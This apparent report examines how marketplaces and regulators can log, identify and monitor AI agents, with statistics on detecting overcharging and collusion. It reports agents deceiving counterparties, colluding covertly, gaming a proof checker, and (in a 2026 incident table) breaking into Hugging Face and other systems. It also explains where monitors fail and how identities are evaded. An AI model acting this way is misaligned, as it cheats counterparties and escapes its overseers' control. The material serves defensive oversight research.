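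The companies also need a reason to believe each other's records. Reid and colleagues propose that each participant digitally sign the part of the log that covers its own agents' actions. Only the holder of a secret key can make a digital signature, but anyone can check it. A supplier can still sign a false record, but it cannot later deny having made that record. If the buyer has signed a different version of the same message, comparing the two records will show the conflict.

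Reid and colleagues also call for a tamper-evident log, in which later changes are detectable. One common way to build it uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character does. If f_n is the fingerprint of record n, the log computes a running value

c_n = H(c_(n−1), f_n).

Suppose the supplier has 100 records and later edits the 40th. This changes f_40 and every running value from c_40 to c_100. The supplier can recompute them all, but the new c_100 will not match the one that the marketplace saved on the day of the deal. The method cannot detect that a record is missing if the supplier never entered it. This matters less for messages, because the buyer has its own copy, but an order book has no second copy.

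The marketplace needs only the fingerprints, so the supplier can keep the records private until a dispute. The supplier can then reveal a single record, and anyone can check it against the saved fingerprint. A price has few possible values, so a rival could compute the fingerprint for each one until it found a match. To prevent this, the supplier has to add a long random number to each record before computing its fingerprint.

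Origin tags address a different problem. Agents can pass on a claim until it is accepted as fact, as happened with the nonexistent contact list in AI Village. Reid and colleagues suggest tagging each shared file with its creator and the evidence it was based on. In the server purchase, the statement about the other customer would be tagged "claimed by the seller", and the buyer's finance agent would see this when it reviewed the price.

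Tags are easy to lose because an agent that summarises a message writes new text. Reid and colleagues describe a more reliable method, in which the agent writes a small program to process the data instead of processing it directly. Other software then runs the program and tracks where each value came from. This method suits prices and delivery dates better than open-ended negotiation, which is hard to write as a program in advance.

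Companies know how to build most of these components, but few systems combine them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for agents as less mature at detecting and remedying harmful behaviour.

### Linking an agent to its principal

A joined record is of little use if it leads to an agent that no one is accountable for. Chan and colleagues (2025) use the term "identity binding" for verifying a person's or company's identity and then connecting that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without identifying the owner to other drivers.

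The identifier should point to one running copy of an agent, which Chan and colleagues (2025) call an instance. If a supplier runs 50 copies of the same sales agent with different instructions, a record that names only the model or the product cannot show which copy made a false claim. The same identifier can carry certificates that confirm, for example, which tools the agent can use or how much it may spend.

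Companies can lose track of who authorised an agent's action even inside their own systems. Reid and colleagues describe agents that act through a service account shared by several people, and agents that serve many users without recording which user asked for each task. In both cases the log shows that the company's agent made a purchase but not who authorised it. Existing identity-management software can fix this if companies give each agent its own account.

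*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents that never registered anywhere. An investigating authority places a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company that provides the agent searches its records for the canary to find the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. For owners who do try, the study uses canaries that depend on meaning rather than exact words, so that paraphrasing does not remove them and filtering them out makes the agent worse at its task. The method avoids constantly exposing everyone's identity, but it depends on the provider having records and agreeing to search them, and an agent running a downloaded model on its owner's computer has no such provider.

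### What surveys of agents and tools have found

Few agents on the market identify themselves reliably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the index, documents 30 widely used agents as of December 2025. The table shows its findings on identification and records.

| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Publishes a stable identifying label and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
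| Uses a label that imitates the Chrome browser | 6 |
| Signs its web requests (ChatGPT Agent) | 1 |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Shows users detailed records of its actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Offers no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

A marketplace that used browser labels to tell agents from people would misclassify some of the best-known agent products. ChatGPT Agent's signature is much stronger evidence, because any program can copy a label. But the signature confirms only that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, not which customer sent it.

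Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence, and did not test how the agents behaved. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Of the index's 240 fields for safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. An empty field means the researchers found no public information. Some of these developers may keep good records that they do not describe, but outsiders cannot plan an investigation around records they do not know exist.

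Tool registries provide some information about agents whose developers publish nothing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers for the UK AI Security Institute. The rise in AI authorship that Reid and colleagues cite, from 6% to 62% of new servers, comes from this study. Stein counted a server if its first month of development contained at least one labelled trace of an AI coding tool, such as a configuration file. The figure therefore includes servers made with only some AI help and omits those where AI help left no label.

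Stein also sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Tools that change something, such as those that edit a file or send money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of tools for controlling browsers and computers. Only 36% of published tools change something, so developers download them far more often than their number would suggest.

Downloads count installations rather than uses, and Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers. The calculation also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, which gives more weight to servers with many tools. The direction of the change is fairly clear, but the 65% does not mean that agents spend two-thirds of their time changing things.

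The number of servers with payment tools rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools do not seem to have grown faster than other tools. The absolute number may still matter more to a financial regulator. The count also leaves out agents that use a browser tool to pay through an ordinary website, and as browser tools spread, registries will reveal less about what agents do.

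Registries can still give early warning of new tools. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its product and eight months before OpenAI did. The operator of the server marketplace could watch registries for new bargaining or payment tools and test them before most of its members' agents have them.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

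The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring records of how agents interact. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and companies that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must monitor these systems after sale and, "where relevant", analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them.

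An amending law known as the Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that buys servers would not normally count as high-risk, and a $600 overcharge is far too small to be a serious incident under the Act, a category that mainly covers deaths, serious damage and violations of fundamental rights. Even for a high-risk system, the duty to analyse interactions does not require the other company to share its log.

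California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful models, who must report the most serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires a company that only runs an agent to record the agent's dealings with other companies' agents, so for an ordinary purchase such a duty would come mainly from the marketplace's own rules.

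Legal duties also presuppose that companies can fulfil them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that regulators expect effective oversight of agents, although no mature infrastructure for it exists at the current scale of deployment.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Srikumar and Nguyen say that a bank would face impractical costs if it logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call. The amount of storage needed depends heavily on the log's design. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to complete a purchase, each step adds 2,000 tokens of text, and the model rereads everything at each step. A log that saves the model's full input every time holds 2.55 million tokens (about 10 megabytes). A log that saves only the new text contains the same information in 100,000 tokens (about 0.4 megabytes). For 10,000 purchases, the logs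 would take up about 100 gigabytes and 4 gigabytes, and either would fit on an ordinary disk. Screenshots from browser agents take up far more space, but for text, analysing the log probably costs more than storing it.

To reduce that expense, Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more closely and running a check that needs little computing on everything before one that needs more. Anthropic used this approach to cut the computing overhead of its filters for harmful model outputs from 23% to about 1%. A monitor for exploitation might not save as much, because a single overpriced deal looks normal and would pass a simple check of individual deals.

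Another suggestion, borrowed from network security, is to log only a sample, such as one packet in a thousand. This works well for measuring traffic but poorly for finding a rare attacker. If a seller tries an attack on 320 buyers and the marketplace logs one deal in a thousand, there is a 73% chance that it logs none of the attempts. The marketplace would do better to keep a short record of every deal, with the price, parties and versions, and sample only the long reasoning logs.

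The privacy objection is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues (2024) point out that if agents do most of what a person used to do, a record of the agents' activity is nearly a record of the person's. Collecting it is also easier than watching people directly, because a few companies run everyone's agents. A government or one of those companies could abuse these records for surveillance.

They propose limiting both the number of records each party can access and the detail in them. A regulator might receive only statistics in normal times and have to convince an independent adjudicator before seeing a named person's log. They also suggest data trusts, in which users' representatives decide who may use the data. Somebody still holds the records, so these measures protect against a curious regulator better than against a dishonest record-keeper. Collecting less in low-risk settings gives more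 protection but leaves less evidence if the risk was misjudged.

Removing names from records often fails to hide who the buyer was. If only one hospital in a town bought 40 servers in March, those details identify it. Statistics about small groups can also expose individual buyers, since the average price paid by a group of one is that buyer's price. A marketplace can withhold figures for small groups, but it will then be slower to warn about a flaw that affects only a few buyers.

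Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A supplier's log may contain the lowest price its agent would accept, which the supplier would want to keep from buyers. Selective disclosure addresses much of this concern, because the supplier can reveal only the order record relevant to a dispute. The same approach works for identity, and Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a credential that confirms a real person is responsible for an agent without naming the person.

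Some conflict between secrecy and oversight remains. A supplier that instructs its agent to invent other customers will call those instructions a trade secret too. The marketplace could require members, as a condition of entry, to let an independent examiner read the instructions in a dispute.

### Why open environments have no natural observer

A company with perfect records of its own agents still cannot monitor at the population level, which Reid and colleagues call the population-scale monitoring gap. The server marketplace can close much of this gap on its own platform, but if one seller overcharges a dozen buyers on each of five marketplaces, each operator sees only twelve of the sixty cases.

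Aggregate reporting would help here. Each marketplace could report how many deals the seller made and how far its prices exceeded the usual level, without sharing any messages. Together, the five marketplaces would have 60 cases to examine. They could combine their figures only if the seller had the same verified identity on all five, so aggregate reporting still depends on identity binding.

Open environments have no marketplace operator to file such reports, and nobody has the authority to make agents register. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents but, according to Reid and colleagues, have no incentive to issue them to agents they do not control. Self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer.

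The technical standards for verifiable identities already exist. Reid and colleagues compare the situation to secure websites before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a site. Agents have no trusted equivalent. Cancelling a credential is also difficult when no central service can reach everyone who might check it. Credentials that expire quickly would reduce that problem, but they are awkward for agents that run for months.

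Companies that adopt the same voluntary standard can still recognise each other's agents and share incident reports. But their records will contain the least information about the agents that most need watching, because an attacker has no reason to join.

Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that cloud companies could help to oversee large groups of agents. Such groups use enough computing power for the companies to notice. The companies would miss small deployments and those on private hardware, and they could learn little from heavy use of computing power about whether an agent is cheating anyone.

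Model providers may be able to observe more encounters between agents than anyone else. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Suppose one provider supplies the model for 40% of agents, and agents meet at random. Its models would be on both sides of 16% of encounters and on one side of another 48%, and it would see nothing of the remaining 36%. Even where it supplied both models, it would have to match conversations from two separate customers, which its privacy agreements may forbid.

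## Detecting exploitation in the records

A marketplace with records of many deals can check whether a buyer's agent pays more than other agents for the same purchase, and whether the difference is larger with some sellers than with others.

Comparing sellers matters because a weak agent may simply buy badly. Suppose most buyers' agents pay $8,800 for the servers, whoever is selling. Agents that run on model W pay $9,000 to most sellers, because the model misreads volume discounts, and $9,600 to seller A. Write P(W, A) for the average price that model W pays to seller A, C for the comparison group of other buyers' agents, and O for the other sellers. Then

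excess = [P(W, A) − P(C, A)] − [P(W, O) − P(C, O)].

Here the excess is (9,600 − 8,800) − (9,000 − 8,800), or $600. The first bracket alone would overstate the loss specific to seller A, because it includes the $200 that model W also loses with other sellers. If seller A were expensive for everyone, P(C, A) would rise too, and the excess would stay the same. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. It approximates the loss from exploitation if the other sellers' agents are about as strong as model W.

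### Choosing the comparison group

The deals in the comparison group should match on everything that changes the price in an honest market, such as the server's configuration, the quantity, the delivery date and the week of sale. Each added condition leaves fewer deals to compare. If prices for matched deals vary with a standard deviation of $600, and each of the four averages rests on n deals, the standard error of the excess is 1,200/√n dollars. With 16 deals in each group, the standard error is $300, so an excess of $600, or two standard errors, is barely distinguishable from chance. Detecting an overcharge of 2%, or $180, by the same standard would require about 178 deals in each group.

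Some differences between buyers do not appear in the terms of sale. A buyer whose servers have just failed will pay more for quick delivery, even to an honest seller. Urgency distorts the excess only if users of model W are in a hurry more often than other buyers when they go to seller A. That could happen if model W is popular with small firms that keep no spare servers. The operator can compare deals with the same delivery time, but usually only the buyer knows how urgent the purchase is.

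*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, looking for false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. The odds that an email contained any of these were 1.58 times as high when inventory was low, and 1.65 times as high when the counterparty had already sent such an email. An investigator who reads only the last few messages of a dispute may therefore accuse the agent that was replying in kind.

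To separate these influences, Li and colleagues used a regression that gave each model its own baseline and accounted for the similarity between emails from the same agent and the same simulation. Otherwise, 50 emails from one dishonest agent would count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. The results are still associations, and Li and colleagues do not claim that low inventory caused the misconduct.

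An operator that checks many pairs will find some that look suspicious by chance. With 20 models and 20 sellers there are 400 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 20 of them even if every seller were honest. Li and colleagues dealt with a small version of this problem by controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are false. At their 10% limit, an operator that flagged 30 pairs would expect at most about three to be mistakes.

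### An alarm that adds up small overcharges

A comparison of averages has to wait until enough deals have accumulated. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which comes from factory quality control, gives an updated result after every deal. Let x(t) be the amount by which the price of deal t exceeds the expected price, in standard deviations. Starting from S(0) = 0, the operator calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

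and raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds h. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up. The lower limit of zero prevents a long run of cheap deals from hiding a later run of expensive ones.

The table shows seller A's deals with model W. The expected price is $9,000, the standard deviation is $600, k is 0.5 and h is 5. From the fifth deal on, seller A overcharges by about $600 on average.

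| Deal | Price | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,700 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | $9,420 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | $8,880 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | $9,240 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | $9,900 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | $9,360 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 7 | $10,020 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 8 | $9,180 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 9 | $9,840 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | $9,540 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 11 | $10,140 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 12 | $9,120 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 13 | $9,780 | 1.3 | 5.3 (alarm) |

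The alarm comes on the ninth overpriced deal, although every price is less than two standard deviations above the expected one. S was last at zero after deal 4, which indicates that the overpricing began after that deal. The average price since then is $9,653, from which an investigator can make a first estimate of the overcharge.

The number of observations needed to trigger the alarm varies between sequences. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an average of 10.38 observations for a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A rule that flagged only single prices more than three standard deviations from the expected value would take about 44. The chapter's average of 465 observations between false alarms is for a two-sided chart, which runs a second sum to catch unusually low values. The formula above detects only high prices,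 so it produces half as many false alarms, about one every 931 observations according to tables published by SAS, a statistical software company. The tables also cover other settings.

| k | h | Deals between false alarms | Deals to detect a shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
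| 0.25 | 8 | 737 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 5.2 |

Raising h from 5 to 6 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays detection of a one-deviation shift by only two deals. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that k should be half the size of the overcharge the operator most wants to catch, because no other chart with the same interval between false alarms then detects that overcharge faster on average. The chart in the last row, with k at 0.25, catches a half-deviation overcharge about nine deals sooner than the standard chart but has somewhat more false alarms.

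At an overcharge of $600 per deal, losses reach about $6,000 over the ten deals before the alarm. A firm that buys servers once a month would need most of a year to detect the overcharge from its own records. The marketplace can put the deals of every buyer that uses model W on one chart, and might reach the tenth deal within an hour.

The chart can also start with a higher sum when there is already reason for suspicion, such as when a suspended seller returns. Starting at h/2 instead of zero shortens the average detection time for a one-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.35 observations, according to the same textbook chapter. On the two-sided chart, the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 observations.

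These figures assume that the operator knows the expected price and the standard deviation, and that honest prices vary independently around the expected price in a bell curve. Real prices are not independent whenever a shortage raises a whole week's prices together, and false alarms are then more frequent than the tables predict. An operator can run the chart on old records it believes are honest and raise h until false alarms are rare enough. It should also avoid recalculating the expected price from the most recent deals, because a slow overcharge would then raise the expected price too.

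### Patterns in who contacts whom

Contact records can reveal an unusual pattern before deals close, when there are no prices to chart yet. The operator draws a graph with each agent as a point and a line between any two agents that exchange messages or trade, then looks for points or groups whose connections are unusual.

Suppose 30% of buyers use model W, and seller A contacts 40 buyers in a day, 34 of whom use it. A seller that chose buyers without regard to their model would contact about 12 who use model W, with a standard deviation of 2.9, so a count of 34 is very unlikely to be chance. The seller may have found a weakness in the model, or it may have advertised in a software package whose customers all use model W. The pattern is therefore a reason to check the prices those buyers paid.

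Searching for a suspicious group is harder because 30 sellers can form more than a billion different groups. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, use a scan statistic, a method first developed to find unusual regions on a map. Each agent gets a suspicion score, and the method compares the average score inside a group G with the average outside it:

D(G) = (mean inside − mean outside) / √(1/number inside + 1/number outside).

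If five sellers have scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the top seller alone gives D = 2.0, the top two give 2.9 and the top three give 2.1, so the top two are the most likely group. The best group of any given size is always made up of the highest scorers, so the operator needs to check only one group of each size. If the scores are inaccurate, this method can pick the wrong group.

Machine learning can also produce the scores. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors, including several that use graphs, on records of agents solving escape-room puzzles together. Each step had a known correct answer, so software could mark every wrong step without human judgement. About 20% of the 17,180 steps in the test were wrong. *MAADBench* reports the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher score than a randomly chosen correct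 one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Examples available for training | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | A Gemma 4 model reading the records | 0.60 |
| Correct steps only | DOMINANT, which uses a graph | 0.70 |
| Labels for 5% of the wrong steps | G-Safeguard, which uses a graph of the agents' interactions, and DeepSAD, which does not | 0.80 |
| All steps labelled | XGBoost, which uses a table of features such as message length | 0.88 |

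Labels mattered more than graphs. G-Safeguard reached 0.83 with full labels but still did worse than XGBoost. TAM, another graph method, scored 0.42, no better than guessing. These results are discouraging for a marketplace, which will have few confirmed cases of exploitation to train on.

If the scores of wrong and correct steps followed bell curves of equal width, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 would catch only about 25% of wrong steps at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.70 would catch about 6%.

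The benchmark measures errors within a team with a fixed procedure, so it cannot show how well a graph method would find exploitation between strangers. Two of its results probably matter for a marketplace too. Detectors were worse at finding the first error in a chain than the later ones, and an investigator needs to find the first. Performance also depended on which model the agents ran on, and one detector's AUROC varied by almost 0.38. An operator should therefore test its detectors again after many participants change models.

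### Screens for coordinated pricing

Comparing buyers fails when every seller charges too much, because the comparison group overpays too. A screen for collusion needs a benchmark from outside the market, such as the sellers' costs or the price of the same servers on another marketplace. If margins rise soon after several sellers adopt new pricing agents, while costs and demand stay the same, the operator has grounds to investigate. A shortage can also raise margins, so the screen has to account for how many servers were available.

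Searching the messages for an agreement is not enough, since sellers' agents can drift into high prices without one, as Huang and colleagues found.

The agents' written reasoning is not a reliable test either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compared what pricing agents wrote about their decisions with what drove their prices. In markets with three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning described its behaviour most accurately, so it would have passed a review that checked only for honesty. But GPT-5 also kept prices above the competitive level, the point at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone.

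A screen that checks each seller's price level can also miss coordinated price movements. Suppose two sellers each quote $9,000 half the time and $9,600 half the time, and buyers take the lower quote. If the quotes are independent, both are high a quarter of the time, and buyers pay $9,150 on average. If they always match, buyers pay $9,300 on average. Each seller's own average quote is $9,300 in both cases, so only a comparison of the two sellers' quotes would reveal the difference.

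*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) argues that every empirical detection method in this field that its authors know of relies on price levels and so has this blind spot. The two firms may not know their agents are coordinated, since agents built on the same model can respond alike without exchanging messages.

An operator can easily measure how closely two sellers' prices move together, but it is hard to decide what level indicates collusion, because honest sellers also raise their prices together when a shared supplier raises its own. If honest pairs still give matching quotes between 45% and 70% of the time, depending on the pair, after the operator has removed the effect of costs, a pair that matches 65% of the time is indistinguishable from an honest one, however many quotes the operator collects. More quotes make the estimate of one pair's matching rate more precise but do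 not narrow the range among honest pairs, which is why *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* finds that longer audits cannot detect weak coordination.

### Language models as monitors

A language model can review more negotiations than people have time to read. Li and colleagues used this approach in three stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified each email without seeing which models had sent and received it. A model then listed the email's factual claims, and ordinary software checked them against the simulator's records of prices, stock and past actions. Finally, a model read the sender's reasoning for signs of intent to mislead.

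The first two stages labelled 12.6% of the emails as misconduct, mostly because of false factual claims. They found misconduct in all 20 simulations, although nobody had told the agents to deceive. Repeating the procedure with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results, so the finding probably doesn't depend on one judge, but all three models could apply the same wrong definition of manipulation.

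Checking claims against records is the most useful part of this design for a marketplace because it does not rely on a model to judge tone. The checks can still raise false alarms if the records are too coarse. Li and colleagues had to exclude claims about how much cash an agent had during the day, because the balance kept changing and the check marked many honest statements as false.

They found no evidence that stronger models targeted weaker ones with this kind of misconduct. This is consistent with the price differences in *Project Deal*, which can arise without false claims. An operator therefore needs to compare prices as well as read messages.

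Mohsin and Rahman measured how many cases such monitors miss. In 2,500 simulated committee meetings, three to eight agents discussed a decision in public for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 of them, some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the wrong option. The other meetings included several kinds of innocent groups that resembled colluders, such as agents that coordinated privately for an honest reason. The table shows the share of the 1,000 attempts that each monitor caught before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

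| Monitor | What it uses | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B as judge | Public messages | 10% |
| Classifier based on word counts | Public messages | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | Internal state of the agents' model | 45% |
| Probe trained on instructed colluders and innocent look-alikes | Internal state of the agents' model | 86% |

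Both judges are small models, and a stronger one might do better. But in 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the wrong option in public before the vote, so the messages contained little evidence. A classifier that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5%. Both judges caught more, presumably because they picked up other features of the wording.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input while the model writes. The 86% is misleading because the probe mostly detected that an agent had received an instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman showed this using agents that received the same instruction but refused it. With the instruction in the agents' input, the probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). When they removed it, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Their reconstruction of AcMAS, a published detector, had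 a similar flaw, flagging 88% of colluders but also 85% of refusers. On a marketplace, such a monitor would accuse agents that had refused an invitation to collude.

Other evidence is more favourable to probes. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to collude by changing the model itself, without instructing them to collude, and their probes still identified these agents almost perfectly (AUROC 0.995). The probes may have detected the decision to collude or some other trace of the training. Only a party that can see the model's internal state can use a probe, and that is usually the model provider, not the marketplace.

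The timing of a test can also make a monitor look better than it is. A simple rule that flagged votes for the wrong option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. The AUROC of the two language-model judges was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. A marketplace that wants to stop a bad deal needs to know how well a monitor performs before the deal closes, when the final price is not yet in the data.

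### Agents that report other agents

Agents in the ecosystem can also act as monitors, since they see each other's work as it happens. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes in detail a Google DeepMind study that was not designed to test this. The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, told them not to cheat, and asked them to collaborate on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The agents had a public board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a channel for reporting faults. They were also competing, because the first accepted proof of a problem closed it for everyone else.

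The agents had solved 37 problems correctly when one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the software that checked submissions. An agent could change the meaning of a problem's symbols so that the problem became trivial, and the software would still accept the proof. Accepted proofs went into the shared library automatically, where other agents found the trick and copied it. Some also passed it on in private messages. Within about 27 minutes, the agents had used it to close all 34 remaining problems, an average of one every 48 seconds.

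| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 9% |
| Followed the rules at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Reported or opposed the cheating | 24% |
| Did not notice it | 62% |

The agents that changed sides had watched fraudulent proofs win while they were still working on genuine ones. According to Kumari, they began to act as if the real rules were whatever the software accepted.

Nobody had told the agents to report cheating. One of them, prover-beta, lost a difficult problem, looked up the winning proof in the library and found the altered symbols. It warned other agents, filed fault reports and eventually stopped working until someone restored the system's integrity. Another, prover-rho, tested the flaw, confirmed that false proofs could pass, and posted a warning on the public board before it left. Several agents proposed a sound repair, checking in a separate environment that the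 finished proof established the original statement.

The reports correctly identified the flaw and included evidence and a remedy, but they did not save any problems. The agents could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block a cheat, and nobody was watching the reporting channel in real time. At one problem every 48 seconds, someone checking the channel hourly could easily have missed the whole episode.

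The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that the work is a case study, not a benchmark. It covers one model in one setting, so the finding that a quarter of agents reported misconduct may not hold elsewhere. Because 62% of the agents noticed nothing, a lack of reports also doesn't show that there was no misconduct.

Peer reports may be harder to use on a marketplace. Anyone can recheck a proof, but an agent that reports an overcharge usually cannot show that it happened, and rivals may file false complaints. The operator can still use reports to decide which deals to examine first, then compare prices before accusing anyone.

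### When most alerts are wrong

Exploitation may be so rare that even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a marketplace handles one million interactions, of which 100 are exploitative. A monitor detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its 10,094 alerts are correct. At ten minutes per alert, a person would need about 1,680 hours to review them all.

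The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 70% at 0.1%. In a marketplace monitor with the same performance, the stricter setting would miss 16 more of the 100 exploitative deals but raise the share of correct alerts from 0.9% to 6.5%. If a monitor performed like their better language-model judge, with 25% detection and 1% false alarms, only one in 400 alerts would be correct.

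Staged review reduces false alarms by applying a second, more careful check only to the deals flagged by the first. In the table, this second check is assumed to recognise 90% of the exploitative deals it receives.

| Review | Exploitative deals flagged | Honest deals flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| With a second check that wrongly flags 2% | 86 | 200 | 30% |
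| With a second check that wrongly flags 10% | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |

In the better case, people have to review 286 alerts, which takes about 48 hours. The 10% rate may be more realistic, since the honest deals that reach the second check are the ones that already looked suspicious. The second check is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes if it uses different evidence. For example, if the first compares prices, the second could test whether the seller's claims match its order records.

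Staging also saves money. Ma and colleagues found that detectors based on language models cost roughly a hundred times as much as conventional ones. If a conventional check costs one unit per deal and a language model check costs 100, checking all one million deals with the language model costs 100 million units. Running the conventional check on every deal and the language model only on the 10,094 alerts costs about 2 million.

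The second check cannot catch the five exploitative deals that the first one missed, and the operator will have trouble counting them. If the operator examined 1,000 of the 989,906 unflagged deals at random, it would have a 0.5% chance of finding at least one. Planting known cases among the real deals is a more practical way to measure the detection rate.

Low false-alarm rates are hard to verify too. Mohsin and Rahman set their live alarm's threshold with a method that needs at least 99 honest cases to guarantee a rate of 1%. By the same formula, a rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999. The guarantee holds only if new honest cases resemble the old ones, and it failed in their tests when the agents' prompts were worded differently.

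An operator can detect exploitation much more reliably by counting alerts per seller than by judging each deal separately. Suppose the million deals come from 1,000 sellers with 1,000 deals each, and all the exploitation comes from five sellers with 20 exploitative deals each. On average, an honest seller triggers about 10 false alerts, while an exploitative seller triggers about 29 alerts in total. If the operator investigates every seller with at least 25 alerts, it has about a 90% chance of catching each exploitative seller, and it will investigate an honest seller in only about one of every 20 such sets of a million deals.

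Counting alerts per seller works because false alerts that arise by chance are spread evenly across sellers, while exploitation is concentrated in a few. It fails if an honest seller repeatedly triggers the same false alert, for example because it sells an unusual server that the price comparison does not account for. The operator should check whether a seller's alerts have one innocent cause before treating their number as evidence. The method also needs stable identities, because a seller that spread its 1,000 deals over 50 accounts would average less than one alert per account.

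## What the incidents of 2026 showed about detection

An alarm is useful only if someone can find and stop the cause. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI's staff had investigated two alerts about its agents in the two weeks before, but they took nine days to discover that the agents had attacked another company.

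The table compares 2026 events in which agents went beyond the systems they were supposed to use. The first five rows are from the OpenAI case, and their dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Event | Began | Noticed | Who noticed, and how | Interval | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages between separate runs | 12 May | About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw the messages and forbidden internet use | 14 days | Forbidden internet access |
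| The agents take over an internal software repository | 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring, after the repository crashed | 9 days | An outage and administrator access |
| The agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face, from a combination of security signals | At most 3 days | Stolen credentials, some private data and four private code repositories |
| The same break-in, traced to its source | 11 July | 20 July | OpenAI, by comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face | 9 days | As above |
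| Agents take over more of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 19 July | An OpenAI security tool, from unusual account-related requests | Same day | Access to internal credentials |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April | Public on 30 July | Anthropic's disclosure | 91 to 120 days | A malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| An agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June | 84 days later | Notice to the Australian government | 84 days | Access to the portal |

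The last two intervals end with a notification, so they are upper limits on the time to detection. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the Claude breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In the Medicare case, even if the agent's operator noticed the access on the first day, the government went 84 days without a warning to check its records.

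### The warnings before the attack

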